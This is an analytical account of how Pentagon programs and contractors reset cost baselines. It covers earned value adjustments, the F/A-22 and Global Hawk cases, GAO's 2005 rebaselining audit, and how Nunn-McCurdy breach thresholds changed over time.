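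The first was a software contract worth more than $100 million. When it was 34 percent complete, forecasts based on the three indices showed overruns of 21 to 63 percent. After the contractor set planned and earned value equal to actual cost, the forecasts fell to between 1 and 2 percent. The government cut the work's scope a month later, so some of the eventual improvement may have been real. But the adjustment alone would have sharply narrowed the range, because it reset all three indices to 1.00.

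The second case looks worse for the contractor. A subcontract of more than $400 million was about 10 percent over cost, and the prime contractor already estimated that it would cost twice its baseline. The prime contractor erased the cost variance without adding any budget, and the overrun forecast by the indexes fell from 9–10 percent to 2 percent or less. Within two months, the subcontract was again more than 10 percent over cost. In the third case, the contractor erased only a schedule variance, and the forecasts returned to their old range within four months.

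In the last case, a $50 million study was running 4 percent under budget when the government limited its funding to the lower forecast. The contractor responded with an adjustment that erased the savings to date from the performance figures, and the forecasts rose to the full budget. The study finished 4 percent under budget, matching the forecasts made before the adjustment.

Bachman concluded that contractors were using adjustments to suppress unfavorable forecasts. The timing in the second case supports him, but he could not observe motives, and he acknowledged that four cases chosen for their variety prove nothing statistically. He defined a single point adjustment as one that adds no over-target budget, so his cases are weak evidence about over-target baselines, which provide more budget for the remaining work, though they are good evidence of how erasing variances affects forecasts.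 When he wrote, he still had to recommend that program offices require notice and consent for adjustments.

Analysts trusted the CPI because it changed slowly on most contracts. David Christensen, an accounting professor, spent years testing this. *EAC Evaluation Methods*, by Christensen and Templin, discusses a rule that the cumulative CPI moves by no more than 0.10 after a contract is 20 percent complete. They tested the older evaluation methods on contracts completed in the 1990s and found that, unlike in earlier decades, average cost performance did not worsen significantly after the 20 percent point.

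The example contract was 39 percent complete when its CPI jumped by 0.30, three times the movement the rule allows. If the work and methods have not changed, a jump that large almost certainly comes from an accounting change. The rule also provides a rough check on the new plan. If the contractor kept working at its old efficiency of 0.70, the remaining work would cost 157 against a new budget of 150, for a CPI since the reset of about 0.95. A CPI of 0.80 since the reset therefore means the contractor has become less efficient than it was before.

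The department used this stability to check optimistic estimates. Christensen describes a policy that required managers to justify any estimate below the forecast from cumulative CPI. A full adjustment disables that check for a while because it resets CPI to 1.00. The forecast then equals the new budget, which the contractor has just set equal to its own estimate. Christensen's study of 120 contracts completed after 1991 suggests that losing this check matters. Even the forecast based on CPI multiplied by the schedule index, which analysts had treated as an upper bound, was on average significantly lower than the final cost.

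Long development efforts are harder to forecast with or without a reset. An article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #108* examined defense programs with at least five years of development and found that index forecasts did not settle within 10 percent of the final cost until the work was about 70 percent complete. Earlier studies had put that point at 50 to 55 percent for CPI forecasts. A mid-contract reset on such a program starts a new index, with no history, before the old one has become reliable.

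### Whether resets improve performance

The Air Force Institute of Technology produced several theses on over-target baselines around 2010. The largest data set is in Thickstun's *Predicting Over Target Baseline (OTB) Acquisition Contracts* (2010), which covers 531 contracts in 114 major programs between 1990 and 2005, with 7,354 performance reports. About one contract in five had an over-target baseline, and those contracts overran by an average of $321 million in 2009 dollars.

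Thickstun built statistical models to estimate the probability that a contract would be reset. She started with more than 75 possible predictors and held back a fifth of the data for testing. In the held-back data, the simpler of two models for development contracts flagged 57 reports as coming from contracts that would be reset. Only 27 of those flags were correct, and the model missed another 112 reports from such contracts. The corresponding model for production contracts flagged only six reports, all correctly, and missed 51.

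Thickstun concluded from these results that the models were no better than a coin flip and that resets might occur at random. The first conclusion is too harsh. Only 18 percent of the held-back development reports came from contracts headed for a reset, so random flags would have been right 18 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the model. The models had some predictive power, but far too little to be useful to a program office. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the databases lacked data on many things that influence the decision to reset, such as whether the remaining tasks had realistic budgets.

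Practitioners would also expect past performance to be a weak predictor. A National Defense Industrial Association panel (NDIA, 2017) said that whether a contract needs an over-target baseline should depend on the remaining work rather than the cost variance to date.

Thickstun wanted to find contracts suited to a forecasting method from a 2009 thesis by Trahan, an Air Force captain. The method assumes that spending follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first and at the end, and does not use the CPI. According to Thickstun, it beat the index forecasts on an average of 71 percent of contracts with an over-target baseline. This is consistent with resets damaging index forecasts, but does not prove it. Contracts that overrun badly may follow the curve better for other reasons, and a forecast based on a cumulative CPI that spans a reset would be easy to beat.

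Only one of the theses tested whether a reset improves performance. In *Contract over Target Baseline (OTB) Effect on Earned Value Management's Cost Performance Index (CPI)*, Jack (2010) compared the slope of cumulative CPI before and after the over-target baseline. Jack found no statistically significant change and concluded that investing in a reset does not significantly improve a contractor's cost performance.

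A decline in cumulative CPI after a reset gives some reason to doubt that the reset restored control, but the index is a poor test of this. After a full adjustment of past variances, it starts at 1.00 and can fall even if the contractor is working more efficiently than before. Without an adjustment, it can rise just because the new budget is more generous. An analyst would have to remove both effects before using the slope to judge management.

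None of these studies separates the effect of a reset from the trouble that led to it. In Thickstun's development models, contracts that were behind schedule or over cost were more likely to be reset, so comparing reset contracts with all the others would mostly compare troubled contracts with healthier ones. A fairer test would match reset contracts with contracts in similar trouble whose contracting officers had refused a reset. It would then compare each contract's final cost with an independent estimate made before the request, because a reset cannot rewrite either figure.

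## The F/A-22 and the 2005 audit of repeated rebaselining

By April 2004, the Defense Department had rebaselined the F/A-22 Raptor, an Air Force stealth fighter, 14 times. In its Selected Acquisition Report for December 2003, the department told Congress that the aircraft's procurement unit cost was 0.33 percent below the latest baseline, which was then four months old. Since the first full baseline, 143 months earlier, that cost had risen by 72 percent in constant dollars, which exclude inflation. The department did not report this increase, which GAO calculated for its March 2005 audit of rebaselining.

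The two figures are consistent. If the unit cost in the original baseline was 100, the current estimate was about 172 and the latest baseline about 173. Because the department had raised the baseline by nearly three-quarters, it could accurately report that the program's unit cost was slightly below it.

### How the plan for the F/A-22 changed

The Air Force started the F/A-22 program in 1986 to counter advanced Soviet fighters. According to GAO's *Tactical Aircraft* (2005), published the same month as the audit, the Air Force originally planned to spend nine years on development, have the aircraft ready for operations by March 1996 and buy 750 of them. By early 2005, development had lasted 19 years, the readiness date had slipped to December 2005 and the planned purchase had fallen to 178.

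Defense reviews in 1993 and 1997 both cut the order substantially. The Pentagon later adopted a "buy to budget" strategy, which in effect capped the program's total cost, so any increase in development cost meant fewer aircraft. In December 2004, a budget decision removed another $10.5 billion and 96 aircraft.

Meanwhile, the Air Force wanted each aircraft to do more. It had designed the F-22 to fight other planes, but in 2002 it changed the name to F/A-22, with the "A" standing for ground attack. It also planned upgrades for gathering intelligence and destroying air defenses. Pentagon cost analysts estimated that this modernization would cost $11.7 billion. GAO thought the modernized aircraft was so different from the original that the Air Force should have developed it as a separate program.

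In 2004, GAO recommended a new business case for the F/A-22, meaning evidence that the military still needed the aircraft and could afford it in the planned numbers. The Department of Defense replied that its routine budget and acquisition reviews already covered this, and did not prepare one. It agreed when GAO repeated the recommendation in 2005. A program could therefore be rebaselined repeatedly without anyone having to show that the revised plan was still worth funding.

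GAO also compared the 2005 plan with the one at the start of full development in 1991. The order had fallen from 648 aircraft to 178, and the program unit cost had risen 132 percent, from $149 million to $345 million. This is much more than the audit's 72 percent, partly because it includes development spending and the effect of the December 2004 cut. GAO later noted that the Secretary of Defense declared 187 aircraft sufficient in April 2009.

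The department objected that program unit cost gave an unbalanced picture. It wanted GAO to also show flyaway cost, which covers building an aircraft but not development, testing or support. Flyaway cost had been falling steadily. It is the better guide to whether to buy one more aircraft, because the development money has already been spent. But the original plan included development, so judging the program against that plan means counting development costs.

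### What the auditors examined

The Senate Appropriations Committee's defense subcommittee had asked GAO how rebaselining affected the information Congress received. Between February 2004 and January 2005, the auditors analyzed more than 650 annual and quarterly Selected Acquisition Reports on major programs from 1996 to 2003. They sorted the rebaselinings and cost breaches by program, military service, type and year.

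The audit left out performance goals, such as speed and range, because most of them are classified, so it can't show whether a new baseline also lowered those goals. If a program held down its costs by accepting a shorter range, the data would show the lower costs but not that trade-off.

The auditors also relied on the department's cost estimates rather than preparing independent ones. They interviewed officials about the controls on the data and judged the controls adequate.

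Of the 81 programs that the department reported on in 2003, 49 had been rebaselined more than once. Among the examples GAO listed, the F/A-22 had been rebaselined the most times, but the Navy's SM-2 Block IV missile had been rebaselined 11 times in only about six years. GAO did not publish average growth since the original baseline for all 81 programs. Its most dramatic figures come from selected examples, so they show how much growth a reader could miss but not how much a typical program had.

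### Comparing costs only with the latest baseline

The department reported constant-dollar growth only against the latest baseline. The table compares that growth in procurement unit cost with growth since the original baseline for the six programs in GAO's list.

| Program | Reported change since latest baseline | Months | Unreported change since original baseline | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
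| Javelin antitank missile | +4.1% | 34 | +207.9% | 174 |
| Family of medium trucks | −4.7% | 7 | +154.5% | 177 |
| V-22 tilt-rotor aircraft | +6.0% | 20 | +132.5% | 212 |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | −3.7% | 87 | +125.5% | 254 |
| Marine Corps H-1 helicopter upgrade | −1.0% | 20 | +101.5% | 87 |
| F/A-22 | −0.3% | 4 | +72.4% | 143 |

The Javelin's unit cost had tripled, the largest increase, and its latest baseline was almost three times the original. The H-1 upgrade doubled in cost fastest, in just over seven years, but the department reported a slight decrease.

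AMRAAM's latest baseline, by contrast, had been in force for more than seven years. Over that time the missile's unit cost fell by almost 4 percent, which is useful evidence that the program was under control. Reporting only the growth since the original baseline would have obscured this improvement. The F/A-22's four months under its latest baseline are much weaker evidence of how well the program was managed. Readers needed to see the cost change since both the original and latest baselines, along with the age of each.

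### Leaving out the change since last year

The department also did not compare each program's unit cost with the estimate behind the previous year's budget request. For example, it reported that the program unit cost of the Stryker armored vehicle had risen 1.3 percent in the two months since its latest baseline, but the increase over 12 months was 21 percent.

GAO found three similar cases. The unit cost of an Army battlefield command system called FBCB2 had risen by 73 percent in a year, and that of the F/A-22 by 27 percent, but the department reported no change for either. The unit cost of the AEHF communications satellites had risen by 50 percent in a year. One GAO table lists the reported change for the satellites as a 2.78 percent increase and another lists it as a 2.78 percent decrease, but either figure is far smaller than the annual increase.

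Congress votes on defense spending every year, so a member deciding whether to keep funding the Stryker would want to know that each vehicle now cost a fifth more than at the last request. Few programs presented this problem in any one year; between the 2004 and 2005 budget requests, for example, the department rebaselined seven of its 81 major programs. But members had the most reason to compare old and new plans for those programs, because the plans had just changed.

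The department already had the data. A congressional staff member with both years' reports could have done the calculation, at least for programs whose reports they were cleared to read.

### Counting inflation

In another section of the Selected Acquisition Report, the department did report unit cost growth since a program's early estimates, but only in then-year dollars, which include expected inflation up to when the money is spent. For the Navy's F/A-18E/F fighter, this almost completely hid the real increase.

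| F/A-18E/F program unit cost | Then-year dollars | 2005 dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate at start of development | $94.58m | $70.20m |
| Current estimate | $94.90m | $96.01m |
| Change | +0.3% | +36.8% |

GAO's table prints the first change as 0.003 percent. The dollar figures give 0.003 as a fraction, or about 0.3 percent.

Inflation usually makes cost growth look larger, but including it here made the growth disappear because savings on inflation almost exactly offset the increase in real cost. At the start of development, the then-year estimate was 35 percent higher than the same estimate in 2005 dollars, because planners expected to pay for the aircraft at prices well above those of 2005. In the current estimate, the two figures were almost equal. Either inflation had been lower than expected, or the Navy was buying its aircraft earlier than planned, or both.

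This doesn't mean that the Navy had mismanaged development. Younossi, Stem and colleagues (2005) found in *Lessons Learned from the F/A-22 and F/A-18 E/F Development Programs* that the F/A-18E/F's development finished on time and on budget. Unit cost can also rise because production costs more or because the order shrinks.

### Excluding smaller orders and new capabilities

The law required the department to notify Congress when a program's unit cost rose at least 15 percent above its current baseline. At 25 percent, the Secretary of Defense also had to certify the program. Since February 1995, however, the department had not counted increases that it attributed to smaller orders or added capabilities, changes it called programmatic adjustments. If such a change raised unit cost by 15 percent or more, officials revised the baseline to "zero out" the increase and did not declare a breach.

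The Army's Comanche helicopter shows how much difference this could make. The Army cut the planned order by 46 percent, from 1,213 helicopters to 650, but the total cost fell by only 13 percent, from $37.9 billion to $32.9 billion. The program unit cost rose 62 percent in 27 months, from $31.3 million to $50.6 million. After excluding the effects of the smaller order and a restructuring, the department reported growth of 18 percent, which it attributed to causes such as added weight, overhead rates and estimating differences.

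That kept the Comanche below the 25 percent threshold for certification. In its discussion of the case, GAO gives the 18 percent figure and attributes the other 44 percentage points to the smaller order. A table elsewhere in the audit lists the reported growth as 23 percent, which is also below the threshold. GAO does not explain the difference.

GAO identified 11 programs for which these adjustments had reduced the growth in program unit cost used to determine breaches.

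| Program and year | Full growth | Reported growth | Reported a breach? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FBCB2, 2003 | 73.2% | 0% | No |
| Global Hawk drone, 2001 | 69.7% | 0% | No |
| Comanche, 2002 | 61.9% | 18% or 23% | Yes |
| AEHF satellites, 2002 | 52.4% | −2.8% | No |
| B-1 bomber upgrade, 2001 | 42.0% | 6.4% | No |
| National Airspace System, 2002 | 37.4% | −0.4% | No |
| MH-60R helicopter, 2001 | 28.0% | 19% | Yes |
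| Joint Strike Fighter, 2003 | 26.2% | 19.4% | Yes |
| Stryker, 2003 | 25.2% | 1.3% | No |
| Bradley vehicle upgrade, 2002 | 16.1% | −0.04% | No |
| F/A-22, 2002 | 15.7% | 0% | No |

GAO's text puts the Bradley's reported decrease at 0.4 percent, ten times the figure in its table. This error also does not affect whether the program crossed a threshold.

Between fiscal years 2001 and 2003, the department reported breaches in 17 programs. Eight more in the table had total growth above 15 percent but no reported breach, so counting all growth would have raised the number to 25. The effect was proportionally larger for the more serious breaches, those above 25 percent. The department reported ten, and nine more programs in the table crossed that line only when GAO counted all their growth, so the Secretary of Defense would have had to certify 19 programs instead of ten.

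### Late notice and classified reports

The annual reports described programs as of December 31 and reached Congress the following April. If the department approved a new baseline later that month, it could wait almost a year to report the change. About two-thirds of the rebaselinings from 1996 to 2003 happened between April and December.

The department approved a new baseline for the Navy's DD(X) destroyer on April 23, 2002, but did not include it in a report to Congress until April 2003. By then Congress had already passed the defense budget for fiscal 2003. GAO listed four other programs with 12-month reporting delays. The average delay was six months for the nine programs that the department rebaselined between the April 2003 and April 2004 reports.

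The department also sent Congress quarterly reports when a program set a new baseline at Milestone B or C, so Congress could learn of those baselines sooner. A new baseline after a restructuring or a cost breach did not by itself require a quarterly report. Congress could therefore wait months to hear about a change that was more likely than a planned one to indicate trouble.

Late notice is a different problem from leaving cost growth out of a report. Until the department disclosed a new baseline, its latest report still showed cost growth against the old one, but members of Congress were debating a plan that the department had already replaced.

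The department also classified about half of the 2003 reports, which covered programs worth $454 billion. In most cases, only the section on performance characteristics, one of 18 in a report, contained classified information. Congressional staff without security clearances could not read the cost and schedule sections either, so a better history of cost growth would have helped them little. Staff with clearances had to follow special handling procedures.

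### The department's defense

In its reply of March 7, 2005, the department agreed with all of GAO's recommendations but called two of the draft findings "overly harsh". It said it had given Congress unit cost information for almost 30 years and was meeting the reporting deadlines set in law, and that GAO was criticizing it for omitting comparisons Congress had not requested.

GAO accepted much of this objection. In the final version, it changed its statement that the department was not reporting complete information to say that the department could report more complete information than the law requires. The department had followed the reporting law, but readers still could not use its constant-dollar figures to see how a program had performed over its lifetime.

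GAO maintained its criticism of the adjustments for quantity and capability. The department argued that Congress had meant the law to catch real cost growth, and that a large cut in an order normally raises unit cost by 15 percent or more even without overspending. For example, if the department planned to spend $10 billion on development and buy 1,000 missiles at $10 million each, the total would be $20 billion, or $20 million per missile. Cutting the order to 500 would lower the total to $15 billion but raise the cost per missile to $30 million, with no overrun.

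The adjustment is harder to defend when an overrun causes the cut. Suppose instead that development costs $15 billion and the department refuses to spend more than the original $20 billion. The remaining $5 billion buys 500 missiles, so each costs $40 million including development, twice the original figure. If officials first adjust the baseline for the smaller order, they compare $40 million with $30 million and report growth of 33 percent. That percentage reflects the development overrun but not its main consequence, which is that the military gets half as many missiles for the same money.

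The F/A-22's "buy to budget" strategy worked much like the second example. The legal definition did not exclude smaller orders, and GAO argued that excluding them could hide the loss of buying power that Congress wanted unit cost to show.

GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) describes the Army's Excalibur artillery shell, whose unit cost rose by nearly 200 percent in 2010 after the Army cut its order from 30,000 to 6,264. Treating that increase as an overrun would have been misleading, because the Army had reassessed how many shells it needed and the program's total cost fell by 36 percent.

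Other cases were less clear-cut. The department attributed a breach on the DDG-1000, the destroyer formerly called DD(X), to a cut from ten ships to three, not to poor performance. But it later found that the program had also faced technical and budget problems, including four immature technologies at the start. The department also attributed a breach on the Apache Block III helicopter mainly to 56 newly built aircraft the Army had added to an upgrade program. The department's own cost analysts estimated that the program would have had a critical breach even without those aircraft.

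Separating growth by cause therefore takes judgment, and the department was judging its own programs. That would have been less of a problem if it had disclosed its adjustments, but among the 11 programs in GAO's table, only the three that reported breaches did so. The department replied that it listed all dollar changes in another section of the reports, but it conceded that the effect on unit cost was "not entirely clear" there.

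In 2011, GAO suggested tracking research and development costs as well, because the size of an order does not affect them. When it applied the breach thresholds to those costs alone, it found 13 programs that would have breached them but had not reported a breach. This measure would help identify an overrun when a program has also cut its order, but it would miss problems in production.

### What the department changed

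GAO eventually marked all four of its recommendations as implemented, although some of the changes did more than others.

GAO had asked for a full history of unit cost in constant dollars, compared with the original baseline, the current or prior baseline and the previous year's budget request. The department replied that Congress appropriates money in then-year dollars, and it proposed reporting costs in both. It added a section to the Selected Acquisition Report that gives unit costs in constant and then-year dollars for all of a program's baselines. Readers could then see growth since the original baseline without finding old reports or adjusting for inflation. GAO's account of this change does not mention the comparison with the previous year's budget request.

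The department also agreed to disclose its adjustments for quantity and capability, starting with the December 2005 reports. Those reports contained no adjustments, so they did not show how well the new disclosure would work.

GAO wanted the department to notify Congress whenever it approved a new baseline. The department said it could do so if Congress asked. It later began attaching a list to each set of reports, giving the date of and reason for each rebaselining since the previous set. This made new baselines much easier to find, but Congress still had to wait for the next set of reports.

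The department solved the classification problem more simply. Starting with the December 2005 reports, it sent the unclassified sections to Congress through a website and put the classified material in separate paper annexes.

GAO had left it to Congress to decide whether the department should keep excluding cost growth caused by smaller orders and added capabilities. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2006, Congress required the department to disclose such adjustments and added breach thresholds measured from the original baseline.

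The effect was visible by January 2008, when Larry Axtell, the Pentagon's named contact for its reply to the audit, briefed an industry group. *Nunn-McCurdy Unit Cost Reporting* (Axtell, 2008) listed programs by their cost growth against both current and original baselines. Against their original baselines, FBCB2 and the Joint Strike Fighter were each up 38 percent, the F/A-18 was up 33 percent and the Stryker was up 29 percent. None of the four was on the list for current baselines, which began at 10 percent.

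## Global Hawk and the 2006 law that kept the original baseline

On April 13, 2005, five weeks after the Defense Department replied to GAO's rebaselining audit, the Acting Secretary of the Air Force notified Congress that the procurement unit cost of the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, had risen 18 percent above the baseline. The Secretary of Defense would have had to certify the program if the increase had reached 25 percent.

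GAO compared the notice with the program's budget records and found that the department had left out $400.6 million. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (December 2005) put the full increase at 31 percent. Both percentages compared the cost with the program's latest baseline. A law that took effect on January 6, 2006, also measured growth from the original baseline.

### What the Global Hawk notice left out

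Before 2002, the Air Force planned to buy only the smaller RQ-4A. It then restructured the program to add the larger RQ-4B, which had more sophisticated sensors. Officials expected the two models to have a lot in common, but the RQ-4B needed more extensive changes to the fuselage, tail and landing gear than they had planned. The Air Force gave this as the main reason for the 18 percent increase.

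The omitted $400.6 million was for sensors, communications equipment, ground station improvements and other items that the system needed to reach its initial full capability. The program office had included these costs in the budget documents it sent to the Pentagon, but they were omitted afterward. Officials there told GAO that the costs now counted as modifications, which the department had historically left out of baseline comparisons.

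That practice makes sense for upgrades to a finished aircraft, which were never part of the original plan, but the Global Hawk's baseline had included some of these items. The Air Force had planned to install 25 signals intelligence sensors on the production line. Under cost and schedule pressure, officials moved ten of them, worth $122.6 million, to the account for modifying aircraft after delivery. The Air Force would still install all 25, but those ten no longer counted toward the unit cost.

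| In 2000 dollars | December 2002 baseline | Reported to Congress | With omitted costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procurement cost | $2,904.6m | $3,416.1m | $3,816.7m |
| Aircraft | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Procurement unit cost | $57.0m | $67.0m | $74.8m |
| Growth | n/a | 18% | 31% |

The department agreed that it should have counted the ten sensors and one radar sensor, which would have brought the increase to 22.5 percent. It maintained that the remaining items added capabilities beyond those in the baseline. It said it had moved the sensors to reduce the overlap between development and production, as GAO had recommended. The move may have had a good engineering reason, but it also reduced the reported cost growth.

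Whether the Secretary had to certify the program depended on a fairly small part of the disputed money. Including about $215 million of the omitted costs would have brought growth to 25 percent, and the department had already conceded about $142 million. GAO pointed to another $108 million for communicating with ground forces, a capability that the program's requirements document called for. Adding that item to the conceded costs would have raised growth to about 26 percent, so the program would have needed certification even if GAO was wrong about every other item.

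By the time GAO published its findings, the Air Force was planning to report an increase above 25 percent. The Secretary certified the program in June 2006. In March 2007, the department approved a new baseline, and GAO noted that this eliminated the breach.

The 31 percent figure covered only the growth since December 2002. GAO's rebaselining audit had listed an earlier increase of almost 70 percent, but the department had counted none of it toward a breach. By late 2005, the Air Force was preparing the program's fourth baseline since the original in March 2001.

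### Two baselines instead of one

From the beginning, Congress had allowed the baseline to move. Senator Sam Nunn introduced the reporting rule in 1981 as a one-year measure, and Representative Dave McCurdy led the effort in the House to make it permanent in 1982. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, the permanent version measured growth from the program's first Selected Acquisition Report or the previous year's annual report, whichever was later. A program's unit cost could therefore rise 14 percent every year without triggering a notice.

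In 1994, Congress switched to measuring growth from the approved program baseline and excluded inflation. This ended the automatic annual reset, but the department could still restart the measurement by approving a new baseline. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2006 kept the existing thresholds and added a second set, measured from the original baseline.

| Type of breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline | What follows |
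| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Significant | At least 15% | At least 30% (added in 2006) | The department notifies Congress |
| Critical | At least 25% | At least 50% (added in 2006) | The Secretary must also certify the program |

A program breaches if either its program unit cost or its procurement unit cost crosses any of these thresholds. The act also introduced the terms "significant" and "critical", although the 15 and 25 percent thresholds were much older.

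To see why the second set matters, suppose a program has an original unit cost of 100 and the department revises the baseline five times, raising the unit cost by 14 percent each time.

| Revision | Unit cost | Growth over last baseline | Growth over original baseline | Breach before 2006? | Breach under the 2006 thresholds? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 114 | 14% | 14% | No | No |
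| 2 | 130 | 14% | 30% (29.96%) | No | No |
| 3 | 148 | 14% | 48% | No | Significant |
| 4 | 169 | 14% | 69% | No | Critical |
| 5 | 193 | 14% | 93% | No | Critical, if the original baseline is still 100 |

The unit cost nearly doubles, but no single increase reaches 15 percent. The department would never have had to report a breach under the old rules, but under the new ones it has to notify Congress at the third revision and certify the program at the fourth.

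The 2006 thresholds also require certification sooner when a program's cost grows repeatedly. Previously, a program whose cost grew 24 percent between one baseline and the next had to notify Congress each time, but the Secretary never had to certify it. Under the new rules, two such increases put the program 54 percent over its original baseline, which is a critical breach.

The department's own procedures allowed a program to receive a new baseline for an overrun too small to report to Congress as a breach. *The Effect of the Nunn–McCurdy Amendment on Unit-Cost-Growth of Defense Acquisition Projects* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Spiers, 2010) describes a default rule that treated growth of more than 10 percent in development, procurement or construction costs as a deviation from the program baseline. The program then had 90 days to get back within its limits, obtain a revised baseline or start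 a broader review.

### The exception for programs already far over

The new thresholds applied to existing programs as well as new ones, but Congress made an exception for those with the largest overruns. If a program's unit cost was more than 50 percent above its original baseline on January 6, 2006, its current baseline automatically became its original baseline for measuring breaches.

The F-22A (formerly the F/A-22) and the Global Hawk both qualified. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline* reported that both programs' costs had grown by more than 50 percent but that neither had a breach on that measure. The Global Hawk did have a breach on the older measure, because its unit cost was also more than 25 percent above its current baseline.

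Gansler and colleagues found that 40 of the 85 major programs in the department's 2005 summary had grown enough to breach one of the thresholds. The exception excused 25 of them because they were more than 50 percent above their original baselines. According to the Congressional Research Service, another 11 programs not previously in breach now had significant breaches.

Suppose one of the excused programs had an original unit cost of 100 and a current baseline of 170. Without the exception, it would already have been in critical breach. The exception set both baselines to 170, so the program's unit cost could rise to just under 212.5 before it reached the 25 percent threshold. At first, the test against the original baseline had no effect on this program, because its unit cost would reach the lower thresholds for the current baseline first. The original baseline would matter only after the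 department revised the current baseline again.

A transition rule was defensible because, without one, the Secretary might have had to review and certify about two dozen more programs at once, largely because of cost growth that predated the new thresholds. But the exception also reset the baselines of the programs that had moved furthest from their original plans, where comparing them with those plans was most informative.

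For each excused program, the U.S. Code requires every later Selected Acquisition Report to show the first original baseline without adjustment, the baseline that replaced it in 2006, and any later revision that the department treats as the original. Readers could still see the program's full cost growth, but the growth before 2006 no longer counted toward a breach.

### When the original baseline can change now

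The law also lets the department reset an original baseline after 2006, but only if the program's unit cost has grown beyond the critical threshold. The Secretary must then tell Congress about the revision and the reasons for it in the next Selected Acquisition Report.

In the example with five revisions, the department could therefore adopt 169 as the new original baseline after the critical breach at the fourth revision. The fifth revision, to 193, would then be only 14 percent above both baselines and would not cause a breach.

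Growth of 25 percent over the current baseline is also a critical breach, so a reset can come well before a program is 50 percent over its first plan. A program that starts at 100 and has never changed its baseline would have a critical breach at 125. If the department reset both baselines after each breach, the next two would come at about 156 and 195.

The law therefore preserves an original baseline through small revisions but not large ones. A program that is 45 percent over its original baseline and has had no critical breach must keep that baseline, while one that is 55 percent over may get a new one, but only after a public review. The department can no longer erase the growth with a series of revisions that Congress hears about months later. A program's legal "original" baseline may still not be its first, which readers of the reports can check by its date.

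The rules for revising a current baseline are looser and depend partly on department policy. As GAO explained in its 2011 review of breaches, a policy change in 2008 limited revisions to three situations:

- a milestone or full-rate production decision
- a major restructuring that the department has approved and fully funded
- a deviation that results mainly from an outside cause beyond the program manager's control

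The Congressional Research Service adds that the policy bars revisions made to avoid a breach. These limits should make a long series of small revisions less likely. Even if the department relaxes the limits, the thresholds for the original baseline will still apply.

### Termination unless the Secretary certifies

Before 2009, a program with a critical breach could continue once the Secretary had certified it. If the department missed the deadline for a required report or certification, it could not commit new money to the program's major contracts. The freeze ended once Congress had been in session for 30 days after the department submitted the documents.

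The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 changed the default by requiring the Secretary to terminate a program with a critical breach unless they certify it within 60 days of the due date for the Selected Acquisition Report on the breach. Before deciding, the Secretary must identify the root causes of the cost growth and estimate the costs of finishing the program as planned, finishing it with reduced requirements, and buying a reasonable alternative.

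The certification has to include five findings, which the U.S. Code listed as follows in August 2025:

- The program is essential to national security.
- No cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability to meet the joint military requirement.
- The director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent cost office, has found the new unit cost estimates reasonable.
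- The program is a higher priority than the programs that will lose money to pay for it.
- Its management structure is adequate to control unit cost.

The fourth finding, added in 2009, requires the Secretary to consider what else the department could do with the money, which is often a harder question than whether a weapon is essential. The cost director provides an outside check on the new estimate, but the other findings are largely the Secretary's judgments about the department's own programs.

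After certifying the program, the Secretary must restructure it to address the root causes and withdraw its most recent milestone approval, as happened with the Sentinel missile in 2024. Until the program gets a new approval, it can't sign new contracts, extend the scope of existing ones or use options to buy more, except where the milestone decision authority personally finds this necessary to restructure the program without wasting resources. The department must also review the program regularly and tell Congress which other programs lost funding because of it.

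This is much more demanding than approving a new baseline, because the program has to show again that it is ready for its current phase. A higher cost estimate alone is not enough to show that.

Few programs have ended because of a breach. The Congressional Research Service counted 24 critical breaches between 2007 and 2015. It describes three programs that the department canceled after a critical breach: the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a set of Army ground radios. GAO considered it unclear whether the breach led to the VH-71's cancellation. The presumption of termination forces a review, but the review usually ends with the program certified at a higher cost.

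Congress later relaxed the rules for programs whose unit cost rises because the department orders fewer items. For example, the Small Diameter Bomb program had a significant breach after the department reassessed its needs and cut the order from 24,000 to 12,600. The program unit cost rose 17 percent, although the price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000.

The exception that Congress passed in 2011 applies to critical breaches and appears in *Critical cost growth in major defense acquisition programs*, an older version of these rules in the U.S. Code. A program can keep its milestone approval if, without the change in quantity, its unit cost would have grown by less than 5 percent over the current baseline and less than 10 percent over the original one. That change must not have resulted from rising costs, delays or technical problems, and the Secretary must find that withdrawing the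 approval would cost more than it was worth. The Secretary must certify the program even if it qualifies for the exception.

This answers the dispute over quantity more narrowly than the department's old practice of adjusting the baseline. It requires officials to report the full increase and explain its cause before they get any relief. It also excludes a "buy to budget" program like the F/A-22, in which higher development costs led to smaller orders.

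### Why the number of breaches rose and fell

GAO counted 74 breaches in 47 major programs between 1997 and 2009. It classified 39 as critical and 35 as significant, applying terms introduced in 2006 to the whole period. Eighteen programs had more than one breach. The Global Hawk had three, and the Congressional Research Service lists another critical breach for it in 2010.

More than 60 percent of the breaches came in four years.

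| Year | Breaches | Critical | GAO's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 11 | 9 | New administration; no full annual reports during the transition; higher cost estimates |
| 2005 | 17 | 3 | New thresholds for growth over the original baseline |
| 2006 | 10 | 8 | The same new thresholds |
| 2009 | 8 | 6 | New administration; no full annual reports during the transition |

The department did not release its December 2005 reports until the following April, so the 2005 figure includes breaches under a law that took effect in 2006. In those reports, 13 of the 17 breaches were against original baselines. Most of that increase therefore came from measuring old cost growth in a new way, not from a sudden decline in program performance.

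The peaks in 2001 and 2009 are harder to interpret. GAO wrote that the missing annual reports "may have affected" when breaches appeared. In 2001, the incoming administration also chose to fund several programs at the higher levels given by independent cost estimates. This pushed the programs over the thresholds but probably made their budgets more realistic, so a rise in breaches can be a sign of more honest estimating.

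Nunn-McCurdy breaches fell from about six a year in 2007–2010 to about two a year in 2011–2015, but this is weak evidence that the law controlled costs. The Congressional Research Service suggests several possible reasons for the decline, including tighter budgets, better cost estimates, fewer new programs and the cancellation of troubled ones. It notes that few analysts credit the law itself.

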